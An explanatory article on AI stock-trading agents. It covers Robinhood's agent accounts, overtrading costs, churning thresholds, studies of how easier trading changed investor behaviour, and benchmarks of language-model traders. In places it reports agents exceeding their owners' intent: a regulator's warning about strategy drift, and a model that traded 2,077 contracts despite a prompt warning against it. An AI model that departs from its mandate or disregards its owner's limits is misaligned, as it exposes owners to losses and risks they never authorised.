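# Automated Trading with Less Human Review: Overtrading, Strategy Drift and Risk

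## What it means to delegate trading, and why it might raise risk

In delegated trading, someone or something other than the owner of the money decides which trades to make and places them. Fund managers have long traded for clients, and computer programs have done so for decades. A newer delegate is the trading agent, a program that uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) to decide what to buy or sell and sends the resulting orders to a market. A trading agent can run all day without input from its owner. Critics worry about the loss of human review, in which a person examines trades, positions or the strategy and can stop or change them. Defenders reply that people often trade worse than the programs do.

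### Robinhood's accounts for AI agents

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker (a firm that carries its customers' orders to the market), began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. It had about 27 million funded customers, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. The customer opens and funds a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in it. But the agent can read the positions, balances and order history of every account the customer holds at the firm, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

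In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) promised customers a phone notification for every trade, a live feed of activity with profits and losses, and a button to disconnect the agent. Customers could require approval for every purchase on a companion credit card, but for trades the statement offered only a preview of the order "when appropriate". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it to act without asking. Unlike a request for approval, a notification arrives after the trade, so the customer can prevent the next trade but can reverse the completed one only by trading again at the current market price.

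The product has grown quickly. At launch, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held. By July, the technology news site The Information reported, Robinhood had added options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something at a set price before a set date. Cryptocurrency followed. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, for customers with no outside software to connect. These agents need approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn that requirement off at any time (PYMNTS, *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*, 2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions in plain English. The customer can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.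 Robinhood has also promised "Loops", which are instructions that an agent would carry out repeatedly, including overnight if the customer chooses. After the September announcement, the comparison site Finder listed Loops as coming soon and noted that trade approvals had not yet reached every customer who uses an outside agent.

The amount of trading involved is easy to overstate. Finder put the total at about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades, an average of roughly $8,000 per customer since launch. Robinhood's figure of almost 30 million a day counts uses of its tools, including price lookups, though Roberts reported it as agents "transacting". A Robinhood vice president told The Information in July that customers were mostly experimenting. Some used their agents mainly for research, and others ran several agents against each other to see which did best.

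### How much the owner hands over

The mandate is the owner's instructions to a delegate, which set the objective, the permitted assets and the limits on risk. In some kinds of delegated trading, the mandate leaves more for the delegate to decide than in others.

A standing order leaves the broker's system almost nothing to decide. The owner tells the broker to sell a share if its price falls to $40, or to buy $200 of a fund every month, and the system waits for the trigger. A fixed-rule program combines many such conditions. One of Robinhood's examples is a "mean reversion" strategy, which buys shares that have fallen unusually far and sells them once the price returns towards its average. The program picks which shares to trade and when, but anyone with the code and the price data could work out every trade it will make.

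An owner who uses a robo-adviser no longer chooses the trading rule. Typically, the customer enters their goals and tolerance for loss, and the firm's software assigns a mix of funds and trades to keep the account close to that mix. Robinhood runs an automated service of this general type, which had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets by late April, according to The Information. Copy trading, in which software repeats another person's trades in the owner's account, is hard to rank by how much discretion the machine has. The software decides almost nothing, but the owner has still given up nearly every decision to a person who may know nothing about the owner's circumstances.

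A language-model agent can sit almost anywhere on this scale, because its mandate is whatever the owner types. The first sample prompt in Robinhood's overview is close to a standing order to buy $100 of an invented share, ROAR, whenever its price drops at least 2 percent in a day. In another, the user asks the agent to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. That prompt doesn't specify which companies to buy, how many, how much of each or when to sell.

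Even the narrow prompt leaves some decisions to the agent. It doesn't say whether the 2 percent fall is measured from yesterday's closing price or this morning's high, or whether the agent should buy again if the share recovers and then falls a second time. A broker's standing order follows a specification that settles these points the same way every day, but a language model has to interpret the prompt and may do so differently from one day to the next. A person who reviews a fixed rule once has, in effect, reviewed all the trades that will follow from it, which is why Finder suggests that cautious investors may prefer a tool that executes strategies they have already reviewed. Reading an agent's prompt doesn't give the same assurance, so someone has to look at the orders to know what the agent will buy.

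### One decision, from data to fill

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop in which the system takes in market data, checks its memory, reasons, executes a trade and learns from the outcome. The language model does the reasoning. The harness, which is the software around the model, handles most of the rest. It covers prompts, settings, memory, the data shown to the model, order checks and execution.

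Suppose an owner with $10,000 asks an agent to keep 20 percent of the account in ROAR and 80 percent in another share, HMNI. ROAR has risen, and the account now holds 60 ROAR shares at $50 each, or $3,000, with the other $7,000 in HMNI. At the scheduled time, the harness calls two of Robinhood's tools, one that returns the portfolio and one that returns current prices. It then assembles a prompt containing the mandate, the new data, any notes saved from earlier cycles and a list of available tools. In the usual design, the only information the model has from earlier cycles is what the harness includes in this prompt, so the owner's risk limit can't affect the decision if the prompt omits it.

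The model calculates that ROAR is $1,000 over its target and returns a request to sell 20 shares. The harness can pass this request to a tool that simulates the order and returns warnings. The order then goes straight through unless approvals are on, in which case it waits for the owner. This wait is the only point in the cycle when a person can stop a trade before it happens.

Robinhood sends the order to a trading firm or an exchange. At any moment, a stock has a bid price, which buyers are offering, and an ask price, which sellers want. The gap between them is the spread. If ROAR's bid is $49.95 and its ask is $50.05, an order to sell 20 shares at the market price brings in $999, a dollar less than the $50 quote implied. The owner could have used a limit order instead, which sets the worst acceptable price but may never find a buyer. The completed trade, called the fill, can be at a worse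 price than the quote if the market moves in the meantime or if the order is large. Traders call that shortfall slippage. The agent spends the $999 on HMNI, again paying a little for the spread, and the new holdings go into the next prompt.

Researchers often describe this last stage vaguely. The survey by Xia and colleagues includes 80 trading systems that researchers had tested in simulated or live markets, but it found explicit transaction costs in the reports of only 47. For the other 33, it is hard to know whether a published profit would remain after subtracting the bid-ask spread.

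### Three meanings of risk

People who say that delegation raises risk may have any of three things in mind.

Variability is how widely returns scatter around their average. People in finance usually measure it by the standard deviation and call it volatility. An account that gains 10 percent one year and loses 6 percent the next is more variable than one that earns 2 percent in both, although both average 2 percent a year.

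Ruin is a loss from which the owner cannot recover, such as losing the whole account or the deposit for a house. How much a strategy's returns varied in the past is a poor guide to its risk of ruin. Some strategies, such as selling other investors insurance against a crash, can earn a steady 1 percent a month for years and then lose everything in a week.

Unagreed exposure is a position or level of risk that the owner never authorised. An owner who asked for low-risk bonds and finds the account full of mining shares has had unagreed exposure, even if the shares went up. The risk can also be lower than the owner agreed to. If an agent holds cash when its mandate was to hold shares, the account's value varies less, but the owner can still object because they wanted to share in the market's gains.

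An agent can waste money on trading without making returns more variable. If $1,000 has equal chances of ending the year as $1,200 or $900, its expected value is $1,050 and the standard deviation is $150. If an agent trades back and forth during the year in a way that leaves the exposure unchanged but costs $30, the possible results become $1,170 and $870. The expected value drops to $1,020, but the standard deviation is still $150. These costs can still raise the risk of ruin. An owner who must have $880 at the end of the year was safe before the fees and now has an even chance of falling short.

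### The argument that delegation raises risk

The case against delegated trading with little review rests on five premises:

1. Automation makes trading easier, so there is more of it.
2. Trades without an edge cost money. (An edge is the return a trader's choices add beyond what the same market exposure would have earned.)
3. The agent's holdings or conduct come to depart from the mandate.
4. A vague objective leaves the amount of risk open, and the agent fills the gap in a way the owner did not choose.
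5. Human review would have caught these problems, and delegation reduces it.

Therefore delegated trading with less human review raises risk.

The claim that agents will overtrade means both that they will trade more and that the extra trades will cost the owner more than their expected benefit. One reason to expect more trading is commercial. Robinhood charges no commission on shares and earns money when trading firms pay it for customers' orders, so, as The Information observed, agents could benefit the company by increasing overall trading even if each trade brings in less. But an agent instructed to rebalance four times a year may well trade less than its owner did.

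The premise about cost is nearly a matter of arithmetic, because a trade with no edge earns nothing extra to offset the spread. The exceptions are trades with another purpose, such as raising cash or reducing a position that has grown too large. Owners may also pay for data. The data services that Robinhood sells for use with its agents cost between $5 and $30 a month, and a $10 monthly subscription takes 6 percent a year from a $2,000 account before any trading costs. Together, the two premises show only that the owner ends up poorer, as in the $30 example. The argument needs something further to show greater variability or exposure the owner didn't agree to.

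Strategy drift is an unauthorised departure from the mandate, in either holdings or conduct. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that the US brokerage regulator FINRA has warned of agents going beyond what a user intended. A vague objective is a different problem, because the agent doesn't have to disobey it to cause harm. A customer can type "Just make money", though The Decoder noted that this was not yet among Robinhood's sample prompts. An agent that responded by putting the whole account into one share would have followed its instructions and exposed the owner to a loss the owner may never have considered.

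Only the premise about review connects the argument to automation. The other four apply to bad traders of any kind. The premise combines two claims, and both have to be true. The first is that human review has an effect. If an owner approves every order without reading it, switching approvals off removes no real review. The second is that delegation reduces review, which depends on the starting point. Someone who trades alone has no reviewer, so moving to an agent with approvals on adds a check. Switching approvals off later removes that check.

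### The argument that delegation lowers risk

The rival argument begins with the owner's own record.

1. People who trade for themselves make expensive and fairly predictable mistakes: they sell in a panic after a fall, buy what has just gone up, trade too often and let one holding grow too large.
2. A program carrying out a sensible plan avoids these mistakes.
3. Human review gives the owner a chance to put them back, by overriding the plan at the worst moment.

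Therefore delegation lowers risk, and less review may lower it further.

When Robinhood launched its agent accounts, the news site Semafor saw a red flag in giving new technology to everyday investors "prone to panicking when markets dip". A defender of automation would see that tendency to panic as a reason to delegate. Opponents of delegation treat the button that disconnects the agent as a safeguard, but the defender would call it a hazard because customers are most likely to press it just after a crash.

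Much depends on whether the plan is sensible. At launch, Robinhood suggested using an agent to check whether a long-term investor's account depends too heavily on a few holdings and rebalance it, a chore people often neglect. It also suggested an agent that builds a portfolio of AI or semiconductor shares and keeps moving it towards the strongest opportunities, which could reproduce the habit of buying what has just risen. A language model also seems more likely than a fixed rule to reproduce investors' panic, since it is trained on human writing, including a good deal by frightened investors.

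The arguments for and against delegation also rest on different comparisons. The case against it compares an unreviewed agent with one that a careful person oversees, while the case for it compares the agent with an owner trading alone. An unreviewed agent could do worse than a reviewed one and still do better than its owner.

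## Overtrading: what it is, what it costs and what easier trading did to human investors

Overtrading is trading whose expected benefit to the owner is smaller than its cost. Suppose selling one share and buying another costs a total of 0.2 percent of the money involved. If the investor has good reason to expect the new share to beat the old one by 1 percent, the trade is worth making. If the expected advantage is only 0.1 percent, the trade is overtrading. Whether a trade counts as overtrading depends on what the investor could reasonably expect beforehand, because chance also affects whether it makes money.

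The number of trades doesn't determine whether someone is overtrading. A firm that trades thousands of times a day and earns one basis point (one hundredth of one percent) on each trade after costs isn't overtrading, while someone who acts on a friend's tip twice a year may be. Trades made to raise cash or to trim an oversized holding, like the earlier sale of ROAR, can also be worth their cost without earning a higher return.

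Account statements don't show the expected benefits of trades, so researchers infer them from large numbers of trades. They compare how the shares investors bought and the shares they sold performed afterwards. If the shares bought don't outperform the shares sold by more than the cost of trading, the trades were on average not worth making, except those made for a purpose other than higher returns.

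### What turnover costs

Turnover is the number of times a year that trading replaces the value of a portfolio. An investor with $10,000 and a turnover of 1 sells $10,000 of holdings over the year and buys $10,000 of others. Each replacement has two sides, a sale and a purchase, so:

yearly cost ≈ 2 × turnover × cost per side

ROAR's bid of $49.95 and ask of $50.05 are each 5 cents, or 10 basis points, from the $50 midpoint. At that spread, a turnover of 0.75 costs 0.15 percent a year, or $15 on a $10,000 account. A turnover of 30 costs 6 percent, or $600.

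The formula is approximate because each cost comes out of a balance that earlier costs have already reduced. The error matters when trading is expensive. If every complete swap of the portfolio costs 2.3 percent, thirty swaps leave 0.977^30 of the original money, or about half, whereas adding up the costs would give a loss of 69 percent. The investor loses about half even if every share they buy performs as well as the one they sold.

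A cost of 2.3 percent was realistic for small investors in the 1990s. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2023) estimated trading costs from one broker's records in a draft paper they sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Commissions were about $56 per purchase and $61 per sale, plus a little over 0.1 percent of the amount traded. The spread added 0.3 percent on purchases and 0.69 percent on sales. Buying and later selling would have cost about 2.2 percent for a trade of $12,500, roughly the average in those records. For a trade of $2,000, the cost would have been about 7 percent, mostly because of the flat fees.

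Commission-free brokers have removed the flat fee, but investors still pay the spread. Larger orders also have market impact, which means the order itself moves the price. If sellers are offering only 100 ROAR shares at $50.05 and the next 100 at $50.15, a buyer of 200 pays an average of $50.10, and the trading cost of the purchase doubles to 20 basis points. A fund will notice this, and a small investor in a thinly traded stock may too, but a person trading a few thousand dollars of a large company's shares rarely will.

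The formula leaves out tax. The US taxes profits on shares held for a year or less as ordinary income and usually applies a lower rate after that. On a $1,000 gain, an investor might owe $240 after eleven months and $150 after thirteen. Tax can also be a reason to trade, since selling at a loss can offset gains made elsewhere. Trades within most retirement accounts trigger no tax.

### Why it can pay to leave a portfolio slightly off target

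Because trading costs money, an owner who wants 20 percent of an account in ROAR should accept small departures from that target. Suppose the owner would pay $30 to avoid the risk of being 10 percentage points off target for a year. In standard models this figure grows with the square of the gap, so the owner would pay only a hundredth as much, or 30 cents, to avoid being 1 point off. The cost of closing the gap, however, is proportional to its size. In a $10,000 account, moving ROAR by one point means selling $100 of one share and buying $100 of the other. If each trade costs 1 percent, the total is $2, which is more than the 30 cents the owner would pay to avoid the risk.

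Narrowing the gap from 10 points to 9 therefore removes $5.70 worth of unwanted risk for $2. Going from 4 points to 3 removes $2.10 worth, barely more than the trade costs, and going from 3 to 2 removes only $1.50 worth. The owner does best by selling ROAR down to about 23 percent, then not trading while it stays between 17 and 23 percent. An agent that restored the 20 percent target every morning would spend more on trading than the reduction in risk was worth. It would also often sell shares one day and buy them back the next.

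The right width for this no-trade band depends on costs. At 10 basis points per side, each point of correction costs 20 cents and the band shrinks to a fraction of a point. With a flat fee per order, it is better to wait longer and then make a bigger correction. These sums are for a gap that would otherwise last all year, so the band should be wider if price movements are likely to close the gap within days or reopen it soon after a trade.

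### Churning and the regulators' ratios

Churning is trading by a broker in a client's account to earn commissions. In *Working on the Front Lines of Investor Protection*, Kelly describes Laura, a single mother who deposited about $13,500 with a broker in 2016. In less than a year, the account lost more than $9,000 and the broker made more than $11,000 in commissions. On those figures, the investments roughly held their value or rose a little before commissions, and the commissions used up most of Laura's savings.

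US regulators look at two ratios. The turnover rate is the total purchases in an account divided by the average amount invested in it, leaving out borrowed money. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return the customer would need on their average equity just to cover commissions and other expenses. In Laura's case it was above 150 percent.

A turnover rate of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20 percent generally indicates excessive trading, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018). Neither figure is a strict limit. The SEC has treated a turnover rate as low as 2.1 as evidence of excessive trading for customers with conservative aims, and a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7 percent has also been enough. A disciplinary committee, however, accepted a turnover rate of 9.6 because the customers wanted to speculate and could afford the losses. A pattern of selling holdings, buying others and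 soon selling those too can establish excessive trading without either ratio. To prove churning, which is a form of fraud, regulators must also establish the broker's state of mind, such as reckless disregard of the customer's interests. FINRA (2021) found such disregard in a broker who had churned five customers' accounts, with turnover rates between 16 and 33.

Turnover is the weaker of the two signs. Brown (1996), in *Churning*, used data from 23 cases to argue that regulators should replace turnover with the ratio of commissions to equity, because commissions harm the client. In a later case, reported in *FINRA Suspends Broker for Excessive Trading*, a broker recommended more than 200 trades to one customer, whose turnover rate was 12, and 118 trades to another, whose rate was 6. Despite the lower turnover, the second customer had the higher cost-to-equity ratio, 28 percent compared with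 25 percent.

The two signs diverge even further when trading is cheap. At 10 basis points per side, a turnover of 6 costs only 1.2 percent a year, and costs don't reach 20 percent until turnover reaches 100. A trading agent could therefore far exceed the usual turnover threshold without coming near the cost threshold. A 5 percent annual cost with no edge is still a large waste. The thresholds were meant to catch brokers who abuse their clients, and an owner can overtrade well below them.

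### What active trading cost households

The best-known study of individual investors, *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000), covered 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9 percent. The average household earned 16.4 percent and turned over 75 percent of its portfolio a year. At these rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $26,900 in the market and $19,100 for the most active group.

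Before costs, however, frequent and infrequent traders earned very similar returns. After costs, the infrequent traders earned 18.5 percent. The active households therefore chose shares almost as well, but they paid far more in trading costs for no extra return. Barber and Odean attributed the frequent trading to overconfidence. People who overestimate how much they know will expect a trade to make money when it won't.

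Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha dispute that explanation. In their 2023 letter, they objected to the SEC's use of the study to support new rules because all the accounts came from one broker, 42 percent of them were in the western US, and the data predate commission-free trading. They also argued that Barber and Odean ignored sensible reasons to trade, such as reducing risk or selling shares to keep up spending when income falls. Their model of rational households that face trading costs reproduces the spread of turnover rates and the low net returns of the busiest traders.

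Their objection is partly valid under the definition of overtrading used here, because a household that sells shares to pay a medical bill gets a benefit that returns don't measure. But the modelling evidence is less settled than they suggest in the letter. In the 2010 draft attached to it, Bonaparte and Cooper reported that neither a rational model nor several overconfidence models could match the pattern in Barber and Odean's data. The cost doesn't depend on which model is right, and it wasn't limited to one broker. In *All Guts, No Glory*, a study of 16,831 customers of an internet broker between 1999 and 2002, turnover again reduced performance because of fees.

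### Investors who moved from the telephone to the internet

The households study compares people who trade a lot with people who don't. It can't show what happens when trading becomes easier for the same person. In Barber and Odean (2002), in *Online Investors*, the subjects were 1,607 investors who switched from placing orders by telephone to placing them online. The figures below are from an account of the working paper by Corrigan (1999), in *Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?*

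| | Before switching | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly turnover | 70% | 96%, after 120% in the first month |
| Return relative to the market, before costs | +4.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Return relative to the market, after costs | +2.4 points | −3.5 points |
| Cost of buying and later selling | 4.40% | 3.37% |

After costs, these investors went from 2.4 percentage points ahead of the market to 3.5 points behind, a fall of 5.9 points. Higher total trading costs accounted for only about half a point of that, because each trade had become cheaper. The other 5.4 points came from worse returns before costs.

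Part of the decline was probably the end of a run of good luck. Before the switch, the investors would have done about as well by holding the shares they owned at the start of each year, so their lead over the market had not come from trading. But their trades also got worse. According to *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (2002), a companion version of the study, the shares they bought after going online did 31 basis points a month worse than the shares they sold. Before the switch, the shares they bought had done 29 basis points a month better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On average, their online trades would have left them worse off even if trading had been free.

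Changes in turnover also varied widely around the average. The median investor's turnover rose only slightly, while a tenth of the group increased theirs by 109 percent or more. Easier trading seems to have affected a minority much more than the rest, though this minority may have switched because they were already planning to trade more.

Barber and Odean tested and rejected the explanation that investors were simply responding to cheaper, faster and more convenient trading. When trading gets cheaper, a rational investor will make some trades that used to be too expensive, but should make only those they expect to pay for themselves. These investors traded more and ended up poorer. Barber and Odean pointed instead to overconfidence. Past success, plentiful information and the feeling of control from placing one's own orders could all have increased it.

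Barber and Odean ruled out a rational response to lower friction as the explanation, but easier trading may still have played a part. Their finding is consistent with overconfident people trading more when it takes less effort.

The harder problem is that the investors chose to switch to online trading. Barber and Odean compared them with investors who had similar accounts but kept trading by telephone, and the switchers' results still worsened by more. Matching them with investors who had similar returns in the previous year made little difference, so the end of a run of good luck can't fully explain the decline. Neither comparison rules out the possibility, which Barber and Odean raised, that some investors went online because they had already decided to trade more.

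### Does easier trading cause overtrading?

The introduction of web access to retirement plans provides a better test, because employers, rather than individual employees, decided when to add it. In *How does the Internet affect trading?*, Choi, Laibson and Metrick (2001) studied two large US companies whose employees could move their retirement savings between funds by telephone and, from August 1998, also online. They compared trading in these companies' plans with trading in 17 other companies' plans that had no web access. They estimated that, after 18 months, web access had increased the number of trades by 112 percent at one company and 81 percent at the other. Turnover had risen less, by 45 and 64 percent, because people moved a smaller part of their savings each time they traded online.

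Neither plan charged employees for trades, so the website mainly reduced the time and effort involved. This is therefore the most direct evidence that ease alone increases trading. The companies chose when to introduce the website, but trading grew gradually afterwards, which suggests they hadn't introduced it to meet a sudden demand. The turnover estimate is less certain than the estimate for the number of trades, and at one of the two companies it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

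The evidence that the extra trades were overtrading is much weaker. Choi and colleagues found no sign that the new online trades were successful, but these trades did no worse than those made by telephone. Employees paid nothing per trade, so even a tiny expected benefit could have made a trade worthwhile for them. The plan paid instead, and all its members normally shared the cost, so an employee who traded constantly could impose most of it on colleagues who never traded.

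A more recent experiment lowered the price of trading instead of the effort. In 2019 the online broker eToro removed a 0.8 percent fee, but only for customers in certain countries and only on share trades without borrowed money. Even-Tov, So and colleagues (2023) could therefore compare the affected trades with other trades by the same customers and with trades in countries where the fee remained. The number of trades and turnover both rose by more than 30 percent. Returns before fees did not change, and returns after fees improved. Customers also spread their money across more holdings.

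This is the clearest case of more trading without more overtrading. When turnover rises by 30 percent, total costs still fall if each trade becomes at least 23 percent cheaper, and eToro had removed its fee altogether. Some of the extra trades also seem to have had a purpose, because small investors could now buy several different shares without paying a fee on each one. The result provides little evidence about the new customers whom free trading attracted to eToro, because they had no earlier record there to compare with. They also tended to be younger and less experienced.

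An AI agent reduces the effort of trading without necessarily reducing the price of each trade, so in this respect it resembles the website in the retirement plans more than eToro's fee cut. Agents may or may not trade more than their owners would. If they do, and each trade costs the same, the total cost rises and the owner needs a better return or some other benefit to make up for it.

Smartphones made trading easier still. *Smartphone Trading Technology, Investor Behavior, and Mutual Fund Performance* examines an investment adviser's release of a trading app. Customers who adopted the app paid more attention to their investments, traded more and reacted more strongly to funds' recent returns. Performance fell more at funds with more exposure to these customers, probably because the funds had to buy and sell holdings more often as money flowed in and out. Here too, some of the cost probably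 fell on investors who had not changed their behaviour.

*Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) examined which investments people bought on smartphones, using records from two German banks to compare trades that the same investor made in the same month on a phone and on other devices. This design avoids a problem in the telephone-to-internet study, because an investor's general appetite for trading that month is the same on both devices. Avoiding that problem matters here because people who later used the apps had already been making ten trades a month, compared with five for other customers.

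When trading on their phones, investors were 8 percentage points more likely to buy lottery-type assets, which are low-priced and volatile and have a small chance of a very large gain. Such assets made up about 12 percent of these investors' purchases overall. Investors were also 12 points more likely to buy assets that had recently ranked in the top tenth by performance, and their phone purchases were considerably more volatile. The effects were stronger in the evening, after the main exchanges had closed, when people may be more tired and impulsive.

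Kalda and colleagues studied one of the banks, which launched its app at different times for iPhone and Android users. After the launch, investors' purchases on other devices became, if anything, riskier. Those purchases should have become safer if investors had simply used their phones for risky purchases that they would otherwise have made on a computer. In a later version of the paper, they also report that assets bought by phone earned less return for the amount of risk involved.

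The smartphone study doesn't measure overtrading directly, because it mainly compares what investors bought, not how much they traded. But it adds evidence about risk to a case against easy trading that would otherwise rest on trading costs alone. Investors bought more volatile assets on their smartphones, the device that made it easiest to act on impulse, and buying such assets makes an account's value vary more.

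## Do AI trading agents overtrade?

Trades made to raise returns are profitable only if the agent has an edge, so whether agents overtrade depends on both their edge and their turnover.

### Do agents have an edge?

Profit alone is poor evidence of an edge. If the market rises 12 percent, an agent that keeps half the account in shares and half in cash will make about 6 percent even if it picks the shares at random. In tests on past prices, a language model may also have memorized what happened, because its training text includes accounts of past markets. The test may also let the agent trade on news before it was published, by pairing each headline with that day's closing price even when the headline came out in the evening.

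Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, designed a test to deal with these problems. Six models from four companies each managed a simulated $100,000, which they could invest in 56 large US companies. They traded through the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, its current holdings and the headlines published before the close. Orders filled at the next morning's opening price, with costs deducted. In 48 of the 91 runs, codes replaced company names and dates to make the period harder for the model to recognise.

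The timing of headlines made a large difference to measured returns. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a company's shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 32 basis points a trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, but it lost 7 basis points a trade when it could trade only at the first opening price after publication.

To separate edge from exposure, Wang compared each account's daily returns with those of the whole market, small companies, fast-growing companies and recent winners. The part of the return these four exposures didn't explain counted as edge, or alpha. No run had a statistically significant edge. The average edge was −2.3 percent a year after costs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.7 to +0.1 percent.

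The result for single runs is weaker than it sounds, because a year of daily returns is so noisy that one run would have needed an edge of about 14 percent a year to reach significance. The average over all the runs is better evidence, since it makes a worthwhile edge after costs unlikely.

The agents' individual trades also suggest little skill in choosing shares. For each of the 9,101 purchases and sales, Wang repeatedly replaced the chosen share with a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank, on average, at the 50th percentile among these random alternatives, and the actual runs ranked at the 54th. When Wang replaced the shares in whole portfolios instead, the agents ranked at the 48th.

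Wang also compared the shares the agents bought with the shares they sold, as Barber and Odean did for human investors. Over the next 20 trading days, the shares bought beat an index fund by 1.01 percentage points, and the shares sold beat it by 0.94. Both groups did well because Wang's list contains companies that are among the largest today. Selling one share and buying another cost at least 0.10 percent in this test, so the 0.07-point gap would not have covered the cost of the average swap. Some sales were meant to raise cash when markets looked dangerous, but the agents timed this badly in 2020. They had 69 percent of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14 percent at its low and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

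The models that traded actively tended to buy shares with positive headlines, but when Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, their returns didn't measurably change.

These were general-purpose agents that read public information about very large companies, whose share prices adjust quickly to news. An agent that has private data or trades shares in small companies might do better. Wang's models were also small or mid-size, but a test of larger models in China had a similar result.

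### How much do agents trade?

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a simulated one million yuan each to invest in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. They hid names and dates from the models. They asked the models for a decision every trading day but told them in the prompt that leaving the holdings unchanged was acceptable.

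The published turnover figures range from 14 to 101 a year. They add up every change in a holding's weight in the portfolio, so moving money from one company to another counts twice. Halving them gives turnover as defined earlier. The cost column below applies the test's charges of 5 basis points on purchases and 15 on sales. The last column gives the part of the whole-period return, in percentage points, that came from picking particular shares rather than from exposure to the market or an investment style.

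| Model | Yearly turnover | Approximate yearly cost | Total return | From picking shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 7 | 1.4% | +61% | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 1.4% | +61% | −15 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2.5% | +22% | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 3.2% | +59% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 3.2% | +85% | −1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 22 | 4.4% | +56% | −7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37 | 7.3% | +1% | −43 |
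| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 8.5% | −24% | −78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 50 | 10.0% | −4% | −62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 10.1% | +8% | −39 |

Every model exceeded the US regulators' turnover threshold of 6. None came near the 20 percent cost threshold, although Gemini spent about a tenth of the account on trading each year.

The index returned 37 percent over the period, and the four most active models all finished well behind it. Trading costs explain only part of the shortfall. Kimi finished 61 points behind the index, but its trades would have cost roughly 18 percent of the account. Most of its shortfall came from the shares it held.

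High turnover doesn't always lead to a poor result. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran 18 conventional machine-learning programs that they had trained on earlier prices. One of them, XGBoost, traded as much as Gemini, with a turnover of 51, and returned 66 percent. Some of that return may have come from the kinds of shares it favoured, so the result doesn't prove that XGBoost had an edge.

In a smaller test, the amount of trading affected the results more than the quality of the choices. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed prices from Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and by then outdated model, traded on four events. It was told in its prompt that fees were high and that it should trade only with a clear edge, but it traded 2,077 contracts and lost $111. An agent that placed small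 orders at random traded 83 contracts and lost $5.

The model lost about 5 cents per contract and the random agent about 6, so the model's choices were about as good as chance. It lost over twenty times as much in total mainly because it traded 25 times as much. Four events are too few to generalise from, and the random agent traded little because Arora and Malpani had built it that way. Still, the model traded this much even though its prompt included a warning against overtrading.

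### What short contests can show

Public contests have had more attention than either of these tests. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran for just over two weeks in October and November 2025. It gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow an asset's price, never expire, and allow leverage (taking a position larger than the money behind it). According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the harness prompted each model for a decision every two or three minutes, and the only goal was to maximise profit.

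Two of the six models made a profit. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok 4 and $4,126 for GPT-5. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a 63 percent loss for GPT-5, slightly more than ForkLog's figure implies.

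The available trade counts come from a less reliable source, BestHub's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*, and were taken partway through the contest. By then Gemini had made 105 trades and paid $908 in fees, or 9 percent of its starting money. GPT-5 had made 44 trades and paid $294, while DeepSeek had made only nine and was ahead. But leveraged bets on the wrong price movements did far more harm than fees, which accounted for roughly 15 percent of Gemini's total loss of about $6,200 and 4 percent of GPT-5's loss.

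A model asked to make frequent decisions doesn't always trade frequently. In one example that Nof1 published, Claude bought bitcoin and held it through 443 decisions over almost 16 hours, until the price reached the target Claude had set at the start.

A longer contest at the University of Hong Kong began in April 2026. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded currencies, precious metals and a US share index at live prices for six weeks. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports results ranging from a 9.9 percent gain for Qwen to a 15.1 percent loss for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, while Grok made about 200. The three most profitable models, Qwen, Kimi and Seed, each made between 500 and 800.

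DeepSeek may have lost because it traded too much or because it used relatively high leverage, as Gemini also did. The contest results aren't enough to separate these two causes, or to tell how the same models would have done in a different six weeks.

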